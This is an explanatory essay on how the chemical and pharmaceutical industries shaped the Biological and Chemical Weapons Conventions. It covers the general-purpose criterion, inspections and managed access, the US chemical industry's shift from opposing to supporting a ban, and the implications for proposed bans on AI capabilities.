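# How the chemical and biotechnology industries shaped weapons treaties, and what a large AI industry could mean for bans on AI capabilities

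## The two treaties and the industries they reach

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 are treaties under which states give up biological and chemical weapons entirely. Nearly every country belongs to both. The BWC has 189 members, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page of the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), and the CWC has 193, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). A state can make these weapons with ordinary civilian equipment, so the treaties affect private companies that have nothing to do with weapons.

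The CWC has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects commercial chemical plants. The BWC has no inspectors, and an attempt to add a system of checks to it failed in 2001. The chemical industry helped write the CWC's inspection rules and lobbied for the treaty's ratification. The US pharmaceutical and biotechnology industry resisted much of the system that negotiators proposed for the BWC.

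That history is now relevant to artificial intelligence, which also has many civilian uses and is controlled by large companies. Some people propose capability prohibitions for AI, meaning rules against building or using systems that can do a specified dangerous thing. Wasil and colleagues studied both conventions, along with nuclear and export-control agreements, for lessons that might apply to an international AI agreement. They observe that the United States rejected a method of verifying the BWC because it was concerned about proprietary information.

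### Dual-use materials

Dual-use means usable for both civilian and weapons purposes. A common example is thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that is also a precursor (an ingredient chemical) of mustard agent, the blistering agent of the First World War. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office for the US Congress, used this example to explain the treaty to lawmakers in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). The Office added that nearly all the chemicals that go into chemical weapons have legitimate uses, in products such as pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. Production equipment can also be dual-use.

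On the biological side, vaccine factories are the obvious case. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist who had worked on the Office of Technology Assessment's paper, explained in *Strengthening the BWC* (1998) that drug companies routinely grow dangerous pathogens to make vaccines, using essentially the same equipment as a weapons programme would. Some poisons are also medicines. Doctors use botulinum toxin to treat neurological disease, so a visitor who found it in a factory would learn very little about why it was there.

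### What the treaties ban

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the first general ban, was much narrower than either convention. It prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to develop, make and store them. The major powers did so for decades. Germany built up stocks of nerve agents before and during the Second World War, the Allies accumulated chemical weapons too, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding to their stocks through the Cold War. The United States did not join the Protocol until 1975. Part of its chemical industry had successfully lobbied against ratification in the Senate half a century earlier.

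The BWC closed this gap for biology. Its first article commits states never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Other articles require them to destroy any stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes, to help no one else acquire such weapons, and to enforce the ban on their own territory. UNODA's summary of the first article does not mention use, but the 1925 Protocol had already banned it, and the two texts together make the prohibition complete.

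A single article of the CWC, reproduced in *Article I General Obligations* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, forbids a state to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to help anyone else do any of these things. It also requires each member to destroy the chemical weapons it holds, any it abandoned in another member's territory, and the facilities that made them.

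### The general-purpose criterion

Hospitals, farms and factories need germs and poisonous chemicals, so both treaties ban them only when someone holds them for a weapons purpose. This rule, called the general-purpose criterion, applies to any agent, whether or not it appears on a list.

The CWC builds the rule out of a default and an exception. Every toxic chemical and every precursor counts as a chemical weapon, except where the holder intends it for a purpose that the convention does not prohibit, and then only as long as the type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty's second article, which OPCW publishes in full, sets out the permitted purposes:

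- peaceful work, including industry, agriculture, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the convention defines only the purposes exempt from its ban, and that the ban covers every other purpose.

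Chlorine, for example, became the first chemical agent of the First World War when Germany released it on the battlefield in 1915. Industry uses it in great quantities all over the world, and it appears on none of the CWC's three schedules, which list chemicals by weapons risk and civilian use. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives it as an example of an unlisted chemical that attackers have used in recent times. The CWC allows a factory to hold chlorine to make plastics, but the same chlorine counts as a chemical weapon if it is set aside to fill a shell.

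The condition about types and quantities probably matters more in practice than the word "purpose", because inspectors cannot observe intentions but can compare the amount of a chemical at a site with the amount its stated business would need.

The BWC has an older and shorter version of the same rule. It bans any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ICRC's overview of the treaty, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, notes that the prohibition is therefore not absolute. A laboratory may keep an otherwise forbidden agent if it can justify the type and quantity for such purposes.

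A rule this broad does not go out of date, because a state cannot escape it by engineering a new organism or synthesising a poison that no one had thought of when diplomats drafted it. But the breadth also makes the rule vague, and Russia objected to this in the BWC talks of the 1990s. Its delegation argued that inspectors could not judge compliance objectively without definitions of the banned activities, agents and quantities. Most other delegations, including the American one, answered that any list would be incomplete and that a violator would look for the gaps in it. They also pointed out that a suspicious quantity in one country may be normal in another, depending on how each carries out its peaceful work.

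Tucker suggested meeting both concerns by keeping the broad ban and using lists only to decide what states must report. The CWC already worked this way, with schedules that identify chemicals for monitoring but do not affect the scope of the ban. The ban therefore covers far more than inspectors routinely check, and companies had more at stake in the choice of what would be routinely inspected than in any other part of the treaty.

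### Who checks the civilian plants

A treaty that limits missiles can rely heavily on satellites, because a missile silo is visible and has one function. Satellites are much less useful for checking a treaty that bans a purpose, because a plant that makes pesticide and a plant that makes a warfare agent may look the same from above. In biology, permitted and prohibited work can look alike even inside the building. Tucker considered an assessment of intent essential to judging compliance with the BWC, because both kinds of work can involve the same agent in the same large amount. Members of a treaty that bans a purpose must therefore either let outsiders go into civilian plants and ask questions or take one another's word that they are complying.

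The BWC has no formal monitoring, and Tucker wrote in 1998 that this had reduced the convention to "a gentleman's agreement". A state that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, but the Council had never opened an investigation by the time Tucker wrote. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union, a member, ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. They also note that Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with OPCW inspections, so states can violate a treaty that has inspectors too.

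The CWC's checks begin with declarations, the reports that each state must file on relevant facilities and activities. Much of the data has to come from companies, which tell their government what they make, process and consume once the amount passes a yearly threshold. Inspectors then visit declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate. These routine inspections don't require an accusation of wrongdoing.

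A challenge inspection starts when one state suspects another of violating the treaty and asks the OPCW to send a team to any site, declared or not. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the principle as "any time, anywhere", and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The requesting state must name the provisions at issue and give the grounds for its concern. The team cannot include citizens of either state.

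A state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but under managed access it can negotiate with the inspectors over what they may see. If it holds something back, it has to answer their questions by other means. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists protective steps that a host may take: removing papers from offices, covering equipment, and logging off computers. The host must then make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered has no connection with the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use these protections to hide a breach.

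Companies care about managed access mainly because inspections could expose confidential business information, such as trade secrets and other data that would help competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment identified this as the US chemical industry's main worry about inspections, since the multinational teams might include people from rival economies. It judged the worry legitimate but manageable, because industrial spies had many other ways to work and inspections might add only slightly to the danger if companies prepared for them. It made this forecast before the OPCW had inspected any plants. The CWC has an annex on confidentiality that is meant to protect such data during inspections and afterwards in the OPCW's files.

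In January 1995 diplomats began to negotiate comparable checks for biology. Their draft agreement, the BWC protocol, would have included declarations by states and investigations of suspected violations. Many delegations also wanted non-challenge visits, in which inspectors would check or clarify a state's declarations without any accusation against it. The negotiations ended without an agreement after the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

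| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1925 | States sign the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war |
| 1972 | The BWC opens for signature |
| 1975 | The BWC enters into force; the United States ratifies it and the Geneva Protocol |
| 1993 | The CWC opens for signature |
| 1995 | Negotiations on the BWC protocol begin |
| 1997 | The CWC enters into force and the OPCW starts work |
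| 2001 | The United States rejects the draft BWC protocol, and the negotiations fail |

### Why earlier arms control passed companies by

Before the CWC, chemical executives had little reason to follow disarmament talks, because most arms control agreements limited the number of weapons that armed forces had deployed and did not cover the factories that made them. The Office of Technology Assessment found only small exceptions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles let Soviet teams into two American plants owned by defence contractors, one in Maryland that made missile launchers and one in Utah that made missiles. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for inspections at civilian sites, but there were relatively few of them. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept any, though it volunteered some of its civilian facilities.

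The CWC reached industry on a much larger scale. A nuclear weapon needs a large, specialised and expensive industrial base, whereas the capacity that worried the CWC's negotiators was spread over tens of thousands of ordinary chemical plants around the world. About 20,000 of these plants, with roughly a third of the world's production capacity, were in the United States. The American industry employed 846,400 people in 1991 and shipped products worth $292.3 billion. In 1992 it exported about $16 billion more than it imported, while the country as a whole ran a goods trade deficit of $96.3 billion. Every member of the CWC, including the great powers, also took on the same duties to report and to admit inspectors, whether or not it had chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment called this a fundamental change in the practice of arms control, which seems fair given these figures.

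The CWC binds governments, and a company has to obey it only once a national legislature has turned its terms into domestic law. Industry could therefore lobby the diplomats while they wrote the treaty, and then lobby its own legislators over ratification and the national statute.

### The trade associations

Companies mostly acted through trade associations, which pool the money and expertise of competing firms and speak for them to governments. The main one for the American chemical industry was the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA). In 1993 its 180 member companies owned more than 90 percent of the country's chemical production capacity. The CMA had supported a global ban on chemical weapons since 1978, and it worked on the CWC with counterparts from Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia.

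The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the leading association for the US drug industry, favoured a less intrusive regime during the protocol talks than the White House's National Security Council wanted. Under its earlier name, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, it also appears with the CMA in the Office of Technology Assessment's list of groups likely to lobby Congress over the CWC's implementing law.

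Members of both associations guarded valuable trade secrets, handled materials that a weapons programme could use, and dealt with the same government in Washington. Why, then, did the chemical companies help build a system that sends foreign inspectors into their own plants, while the drug companies fought much of a system that would have sent them into theirs?

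## Why the US chemical industry changed sides

In the 1920s the American chemical industry helped to defeat a treaty that required far less of it than the CWC does. It was still lobbying for more spending on chemical warfare in the 1960s. By 1990 two American companies were refusing to sell the Army an ingredient of nerve gas, and the CMA had been working for a global ban on chemical weapons for years. Accounts differ on how much of this change came from concern for reputation and how much from money.

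### The defeat of the Geneva Protocol

In 1922 the US Senate approved, without a dissenting vote, a treaty that would have banned poison gas and set rules for submarines. It never took effect because France objected to the submarine rules. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the ban on gas and extended it to germ warfare. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the Protocol in 1926, but the full Senate never voted on it. NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* attributes this to strong lobbying by the chemical industry and by the Chemical Warfare Service, the branch of the Army responsible for gas. The U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol* also mentions strong lobbying but does not name the lobbyists. The American Chemical Society, the professional body for chemists, had adopted a resolution against the Protocol on 3 August 1925, less than seven weeks after its signing. Veterans'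 groups also opposed the Protocol.

The Senate had accepted much the same ban four years earlier, so the lobbying probably made a difference. But NTI notes that the American delegation that negotiated the 1922 treaty included a senator, which may explain why his colleagues received it so well.

The Chemical Warfare Service had the most obvious interest in the outcome, because a country that renounced gas would have less reason to pay for a branch that specialised in it. The companies' interest was less direct. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, writes that a committee at the 1922 conference concluded that no one could regulate the production of war gases, since most toxic compounds also had civilian uses. Negotiators in Geneva faced the same difficulty in 1925. They banned the use of gas but not its production, so companies could keep making everything they had made before.

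The Protocol threatened the industry's claim to be vital to national defence. A well-developed chemical industry was a symbol of national power in the 1920s, according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), and a government that expected gas attacks would want to keep its chemical companies strong. The American Chemical Society's members were individual chemists and engineers, not companies, but many presumably worked in industry, as about 70 percent did by 1973. The veterans who opposed the Protocol had no evident commercial stake, which suggests that some opponents simply believed the country needed gas weapons.

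### Napalm and Agent Orange

The partnership between the Army and the chemical companies continued after the Second World War. HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, a summary of research by the political scientist Karen Winzoski, describes lobbying by the Army Chemical Corps and the Armed Forces Chemical Association, an industry-funded group of officers and executives. Pentagon spending on chemical and biological warfare research rose from $35 million in 1959 to $158 million in 1964. In 1962 the Pentagon contracted ten manufacturers to research defoliants, chemicals that strip the leaves from trees.

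These contracts may have mattered to the firms that held them, but they were minor for the industry as a whole. The entire research budget for 1964 was less than 1 percent of the $27.7 billion of business the industry did in 1960, and only part of that budget went to companies.

The Office of Technology Assessment traces the industry's change of attitude to the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm, a jellied incendiary, and the defoliant Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military production could seriously damage their image. The editor of the trade journal *Chemtech* remembered students on one campus in the late 1960s making a recruiter from Dow Chemical, which produced napalm, feel very unwelcome.

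The trouble over Agent Orange lasted longer. Making one of its components also produced a dioxin, a highly toxic compound that researchers linked to cancers and to birth defects in animals. The Pentagon stopped buying herbicides from private firms in 1970, after the environmental damage became public. Studies it commissioned could not establish whether dioxin had caused veterans' illnesses or birth defects in their children. Seven chemical companies nevertheless agreed in 1984 to pay $180 million to exposed soldiers and their survivors. They then sued the federal government to make it share the cost, and lost.

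Agent Orange therefore lost the companies money as well as public goodwill. Executives could have concluded from the financial losses alone that selling chemicals to the military was bad business.

The American Chemical Society changed its position in September 1970. Its board voted on 13 September to support ratification of the Geneva Protocol, and its council followed two days later. Their resolution expressly replaced the one of August 1925. Alan Nixon (1973), then the Society's president, described this history in a letter to Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee.

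President Richard Nixon had resubmitted the Protocol to the Senate on 19 August 1970, less than four weeks before the board's vote, and the resolution endorsed his action. That vote alone does not show that the Society was acting independently of the government, but by 1973 it was asking for more than the government wanted. The administration maintained that the Protocol did not cover tear gas, herbicides or napalm. That June the Society's board, with one dissent, endorsed a Senate resolution that favoured approving the Protocol without any such qualification, and the council agreed in August. Most of the Society's members worked in industry, yet it was now opposing an exemption for the products that had caused companies so much trouble. This is good evidence of opinion among chemists, though weaker evidence of what their employers thought.

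### Refusing to supply binary weapons

The companies faced a more direct test when the Army wanted to make chemical weapons again. The United States had informally stopped producing them in 1969. In September 1973 the Army announced plans for binary weapons, which keep two less toxic chemicals apart and mix them into a nerve agent on the way to the target. This makes them safer to store and transport than older shells filled with finished agent.

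Congress rejected the Army's first requests to fund the programme. It approved funding with conditions in June 1985, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, whose text dates from the end of 1989. One condition was that the Army could assemble the weapons only if countries had not yet concluded a treaty banning them. Supporters argued that the programme would deter a Soviet chemical attack and put pressure on Moscow to accept inspections.

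The Army needed private suppliers. In December 1981 it asked manufacturers to bid to produce chemicals for the nerve agent sarin, and the Pentagon asked large firms whether they would make a component of VX, another nerve agent. Every large company the Pentagon contacted refused, according to HuffPost UK. The Pentagon then obtained money for a plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, where it could make the ingredients itself.

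Production began in 1987, but it depended on thionyl chloride, a common industrial chemical. The Army drew on stocks from the 1950s until they ran out in January 1990. Only two American companies then made the chemical commercially, Occidental Chemical and Mobay. Both turned down an order for 160,000 pounds of it, and the production line stopped. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the companies cited policies against sales that would contribute to the spread of chemical weapons. A Mobay spokesman told Time magazine that it was "not ethical" to get involved.

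The Pentagon considered using an old law to force the sale but never did. Within months President George H. W. Bush had offered to halt binary production as part of a chemical disarmament agreement with the Soviet Union. According to HuffPost UK's summary, Winzoski concludes that the companies' refusal left him no other option. This seems too strong, because his government had a legal way to get the chemical. Her explanation of why the Pentagon held back is more persuasive, since by 1990 the Army, like the industry, had reason to fear bad publicity. She argues that the Pentagon expected the companies to use a court fight to tell Americans that the Army, not the industry, was responsible for chemical weapons.

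The refusals are weak evidence of the companies' principles, because refusing cost them little. The government's latest offer for the binary project was $124.5 million, much of which would have gone to state-run plants, while the American chemical industry was worth $295 billion in 1989. The two companies also had particular reasons for caution. Mobay belonged to the West German firm Bayer (Roanoke Times, *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales*, 1990), and the US government had been criticising West German companies for several years for helping Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Occidental's parent company already owned Hooker Chemical when the scandal broke over the toxic waste Hooker had buried at Love Canal, in New York State.

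Some American suppliers did not share the new attitude of the industry's large, well-known companies and were less careful about their customers. In the late 1980s Alcolac, a manufacturer in Baltimore, agreed to plead guilty to knowingly breaking export law by selling thiodiglycol, the mustard agent precursor found in pen ink, abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient* reported that prosecutors had also charged two businessmen with selling the chemical to Iran and Iraq. Investigators traced 90 tons of Alcolac's product to the trade, enough to make about 90 tons of mustard gas.

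### The trade association's decisions of 1978 and 1987

The Office of Technology Assessment dates the CMA's support for a ban to 1978, but UNIDIR says the industry became interested in the talks only once they sped up in 1986 and 1987 and a treaty suddenly seemed achievable.

The two accounts are compatible if the early support was mostly in principle. For years the talks were deadlocked over whether foreign inspectors could enter a country's sites, so companies could endorse a ban without expecting it to bind them soon. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspections. On 12 October the CMA's board announced a formal policy that supported the planned convention and committed the industry to work for it. The association also set up a group of senior executives from ten major companies, who met regularly with government officials.

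Along with its support, the board urged the US government to press for the protection of confidential business information. It also opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian production and warned that no routine inspection system could be foolproof. UNIDIR calls the decision a hard choice for the industry, since the treaty would mean extra work and might expose valuable secrets. The CMA was offering its help while trying to limit the treaty's burden on its members. It continued this effort with foreign associations at a conference in Canberra in 1989.

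### Weighing the industry's reasons

The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for the CMA's support. American companies no longer made chemical weapons and had no economic stake in them. The association wanted to help shape the treaty rather than have an unsatisfactory one imposed on it. It also expected good publicity from supporting a ban and serious damage to its image from opposing one.

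Without an economic stake in chemical weapons, companies had little to lose by supporting a ban, but that does not explain why they made the effort. The explanation also fits the dates poorly. NTI's *United States Chemical Overview* records that the Army made its sarin at its own Rocky Mountain Arsenal, near Denver, and stopped in 1957 because it had enough. The lobbying for more chemical warfare research came after that. From 1981 the binary programme offered companies a new stake, but the large ones declined it, so their lack of involvement was by then partly their own decision, which also needs explaining.

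The wish to shape the treaty explains the timing of the 1987 policy much better. The board acted two months after the Soviet concession made inspections of private plants a serious prospect, and most of its requests concerned those inspections. But companies that dislike a coming treaty can also try to block it, as part of this industry did in 1926. The CMA must have thought either that opposition would fail or that it would do the industry too much harm, and in the second case public image would again be part of the explanation.

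In "Opting Out of the Iron Triangle" (Nonproliferation Review, 2011), named after a term for the alliance between the military, Congress and defence contractors, Winzoski argues that the industry changed its position largely to repair the reputation it had acquired through Agent Orange and other incidents of the 1970s and 1980s. Some of these incidents came too late to explain the industry's first steps. The Agent Orange settlement, for example, came six years after the CMA began to support a ban and more than two years after companies first refused to supply the binary programme. Napalm and the early controversy over herbicides are more likely to explain those decisions, and the later scandals could have strengthened the industry's commitment by 1987.

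Another weakness of the evidence for the image explanation is that it relies heavily on what the industry said about itself. Winzoski drew on scientific and trade publications from 1959 to 2005, such as *Chemical & Engineering News* and *Chemical Week*. Such magazines reliably record what executives were willing to say in public, and executives would rather talk about responsibility than about profit. The Office of Technology Assessment's account has the same weakness. The office took its point about shaping the treaty from Kyle Olson, an analyst who had written about the convention from an industry perspective. A CMA lawyer reviewed its paper before publication, and Will Carpenter, the chairman of the CMA's chemical weapons group, sat on the advisory panel. None of this makes the stated reasons false.

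The article in the Nonproliferation Review draws on public policy research which holds that an industry will accept apparently costly rules if they repair its image and bring greater profits in the long run. On this view, the chemical industry accepted the costs of regulation to restore its reputation because a good reputation is a business asset. Four years earlier, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, a thesis by Winzoski that also used interviews with people in industry and government, had concluded that companies involved in defence can pursue "more enlightened ends" than their own financial interests. The motive matters because a company that supports a ban for its image has much less reason to keep supporting it after the public loses interest than one that supports it out of conviction.

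Exports explain the industry's later support for ratification better than they explain why it changed sides. The industry ran a large trade surplus, and in 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a possible loosening of US export controls under the treaty would give companies "a strong incentive" to support it. But the treaty's text was complete by then, and the Office expected the full benefit to take several years to arrive. In 1978, no treaty was close enough for companies to calculate such gains. The demands that the CMA made in October 1987, at least as UNIDIR reports them, were about secrecy and inspections and did not include trade.

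### European and Japanese companies

Foreign chemical companies came to support a ban at almost the same time as American ones, even though they had no Agent Orange scandal of their own. This suggests that the scandal was not the main reason the US industry changed sides. The European association, CEFIC, issued a statement on 7 December 1987, eight weeks after the CMA's announcement. UNIDIR describes CEFIC's views and those of the Japan Chemical Industry Association as similar to the American ones. Industry experts from the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan met in Switzerland in 1987 and in each of the next two years. Most of the associations advised negotiators on protecting confidential information, reporting data and conducting inspections.

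This suggests that the prospect of a treaty with inspections mattered more in 1987 than any purely American experience. Concern about image could still have been a cause, since European companies also had reputations to protect and West German firms were being criticized over Libya. Much less is known about the European and Japanese associations' reasons for their decisions than about the CMA's.

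Internal industry records would help to distinguish between the explanations. Minutes of the CMA board from 1978 and 1987 might show whether members talked mainly about public hostility, inspections or foreign sales. Knowing which companies pushed for the policy first would also help. If image was the main cause, the early supporters should include Dow and the other firms that the public associated with Vietnam. If exports were the main cause, the early supporters should be the companies with the most foreign business, whatever their reputation at home. If the aim was to control the inspections, the companies with the most valuable secrets should have led, and their interest should have risen sharply in 1987, when the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors in.

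## How chemical companies changed the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention

About 40 states negotiated the CWC at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, working from a shared draft that delegates called the rolling text. Chemical companies had no vote, but they influenced the draft by advising their own governments, talking to foreign delegations, and letting inspectors practice at their plants. Several rules in the finished treaty suited them, but it is often hard to tell whether companies were the reason for those rules, because governments also had secrets to protect and much of the testimony about the industry's influence comes from two men who spoke for the CMA, Will Carpenter and Kyle Olson.

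### Advice from the CMA's executives

Carpenter, a vice president in Monsanto's agricultural business, led the CMA's ten-company group of executives, which lobbied foreign governments as well as the American one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992), the record of a hearing that May, includes a letter from the CMA to the committee's chairman. The CMA wrote that company representatives had travelled to Geneva frequently over the previous five years to consult the American and other delegations. It also took credit for getting foreign trade associations to agree on a common position.

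The CMA had an obvious interest in presenting itself to a senator as helpful, but other evidence supports the basic facts. UNIDIR mentions several meetings with negotiators in Geneva. In the last week of June 1989, for example, associations from the United States, Canada, Australia, Western Europe and Japan met among themselves and with delegations.

The diplomats could also learn about the industry through Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, which ran workshops on chemical weapons from 1974. Trapp, a former OPCW official, recalls in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) that these included visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, years before the CMA adopted its formal policy. Trapp believes Pugwash gave negotiators and experts a place to work on questions that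 were not yet ready for formal talks.

### The Canberra conference

The largest meeting between governments and the industry began as an attempt to control exports. In March 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, announced that Australia would host a conference on the trade in chemicals and equipment that could be used to make weapons. Many developing countries were hostile because they saw export controls as a way to keep technology from them. Other governments thought another conference was unnecessary so soon after one in Paris that January. By June Australia had made support for the Geneva negotiations the theme instead.

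The Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. UNIDIR counted 66 states at the conference, and the Office of Technology Assessment put attendance at about 400 delegates. The Office calculated that the industry representatives spoke for about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. These representatives came from trade associations, so the figure does not mean that each company had agreed to anything.

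On the third day the industry announced a joint statement promising to work with governments for a global ban and to add momentum to the Geneva talks. Tom Reynolds, Australia's chief industry delegate, said the world's chemical industry had never before made a statement on anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that the major producers had disagreed about inspections and had needed months of private negotiation. Poorer countries were the last to agree, because they worried a ban would slow their economic development.

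The industry gave up very little by making the statement. The newspaper listed Iran and Iraq among the parties to it, a year after a war in which Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale. The statement also served the industry's commercial interests, since the industry asked for a treaty that would protect the free exchange of chemicals and technology. Most developing countries wanted this too. A company that sells chemicals abroad would probably prefer one worldwide treaty to a growing number of national export controls.

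Some associations made more practical commitments. The CMA announced a voluntary programme in which 175 American firms would review their export procedures and report suspicious orders to the government. Associations in West Germany, Britain, Italy, France, Switzerland and Japan said they had similar arrangements or would soon introduce them.

The most important result of Canberra for the treaty text was a new industry forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators. UNIDIR expected it to bring in companies from around the world, including poorer countries. But the six member associations that the Office of Technology Assessment lists came from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain.

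The Office credited this forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect company data. It thought the industry's experts had most influence on the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. Carpenter went further and claimed that the industry had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what the treaty needed to be technically sound.

### Rehearsals at working plants

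Governments tested the draft rules through national trial inspections, in which a country inspected one of its own sites as if the treaty were already in force. Canada reported its second trial in August 1990, according to a news chronology printed with Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990). The site was a Merck Frosst drug factory in Quebec that made many products. The inspectors concentrated more on how the factory consumed a Schedule 2 chemical and mixed it into its products than on how the chemical was made.

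The Canadians wanted to know whether inspectors could verify this work from an audit trail, the records of a chemical's path from delivery to finished product. They also examined how this would affect confidential business information, and whether the factory's quality-control procedures could serve as an additional check. A company's records can show that no chemical has gone missing, but they can also reveal its suppliers and how it makes its products. Negotiators needed a working factory's help to find out how much of this material an inspector had to read.

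Other countries chose different kinds of plant. In June 1990 Iran inspected a plant that made the pesticide DDVP from a Schedule 3 chemical, trimethyl phosphite. Papers of the Conference on Disarmament also include reports on a trial in Egypt and on France's second trial. The CMA told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that its members had hosted five trials in the United States by May 1992, most of them at commercial sites.

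These rehearsals are good evidence that companies gave negotiators practical knowledge, but they are harder to connect with particular treaty rules. The link is much clearer for a trial at British military sites, which exposed a problem and led to a rule.

### The origin of managed access

Managed access began as a way for governments to protect military secrets. While the Soviet Union was still resisting mandatory challenge inspections, Britain proposed that an accused state could offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors observe a building from outside or take samples around it. In UNIDIR's view, this proposal helped lead to the Soviet concession of August 1987. Moscow later accepted the stricter American position, which allowed no alternatives.

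Britain then practised challenge inspections on its own sites and had completed six by December 1990. According to Cooper, the technical adviser to the British delegation, hosts in the early inspections conceded access little by little, which frustrated the inspectors, particularly when they struggled to get into a building and found it empty. The frustration made inspectors more suspicious, and they demanded more access, so hosts who tried to hide as much as possible came under greater pressure to let them in.

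The British solution was random selective access. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20 percent of the visible bunkers to enter. Staff first covered sensitive features inside the chosen bunkers, while others checked that the staff carried nothing out. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided a particularly secret building into about forty zones and let the inspectors choose up to a fifth of them. Although one inspector was a nuclear scientist, the covers and the limited choice kept the team from working out what the building was for.

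Cooper argued that the inspectors' free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. This is too optimistic for a small stock. A random 20 percent sample would miss weapons hidden in a single bunker four times out of five, but if the weapons filled ten bunkers, it would miss all of them only about one time in ten. Still, even a one-in-five risk of exposure might deter a cautious government from hiding a small stock.

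The treaty's verification annex allows a host to use random selective access in a challenge inspection. Cooper had also recommended the simpler protective steps that the treaty allows, such as covering equipment. Other governments were running similar trials. France held its first trial at an army ammunition depot in June 1990, concluded that it needed more, and reported a second to the Conference on Disarmament in February 1991.

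Chemical companies thus owe one of their most useful protections largely to a government that wanted to hide its nuclear weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment noticed a similar pattern in the wider talks, where American negotiators often stressed the industry's trade secrets but had far more difficulty shielding national-security information, especially at military and intelligence sites. Trade secrets may have been easier to discuss in public.

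### Notice, time limits and confidential data

The industry more plausibly influenced the rules for routine inspections, which mostly concern commercial plants. Inspectors must give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant, and they may stay for up to 96 hours. At Schedule 3 plants they must give 120 hours' notice and leave within 24 hours. A government can also negotiate a facility agreement with the OPCW to fix the terms and scope of inspections at a particular site in advance. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions all these provisions as protections for trade secrets. With five days' warning, for instance, a company can decide which equipment to cover and what its staff should say.

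The trade associations had advised negotiators on inspections, but governments could have thought of notice periods and facility agreements without them. The American plan for challenge inspections already had a 48-hour deadline, and the 1989 draft provided for agreements on inspection arrangements at chemical weapons stores. Companies probably influenced the details, such as how long an inspection of a working plant needs to take, more than the basic idea.

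The development of the treaty's confidentiality rules can be traced through more documents. The CMA asked for the protection of business information in October 1987. By early 1989 a working group of the Conference on Disarmament had taken up confidentiality in inspections of the chemical industry. In June 1992 the chairman of the negotiations listed an annex on confidential information among the provisions that delegations had agreed to, at least tentatively (Conference on Disarmament, *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1992).

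This sequence is consistent with the industry's claim to have influenced the text, but it doesn't prove it. Delegates had reason to write a confidentiality annex even if no company had asked for one, because Western governments also worried about their companies' secrets and had secrets of their own. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, attributed the confidentiality problem both to business information, which the industry emphasised, and to the security interests of states.

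### The June 1991 proposal

In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked for inspectors to have access to many more chemical plants. The planned inspections concentrated on plants that produced dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Under the industry's proposal, every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors would be open to inspection, whatever it was making at the time, and inspectors would choose plants at random. In exchange, the companies wanted procedures to protect their legitimate business interests.

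Less than four years earlier, the CMA's board had opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian production. Its new position makes commercial sense if the number of inspections stays roughly the same while the number of eligible plants rises. If inspectors make 200 visits a year, for example, increasing the number of eligible plants from 1,000 to 10,000 lengthens the average gap between visits to each plant from five years to fifty. The wider rules would also extend the same duties to foreign competitors that the narrower rules did not cover.

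The proposal also had a security benefit. A government that wanted to make weapons secretly could have used an ordinary plant that wasn't on the inspectors' list. Random inspections would make this riskier, even if the chance of a visit to any particular plant was low.

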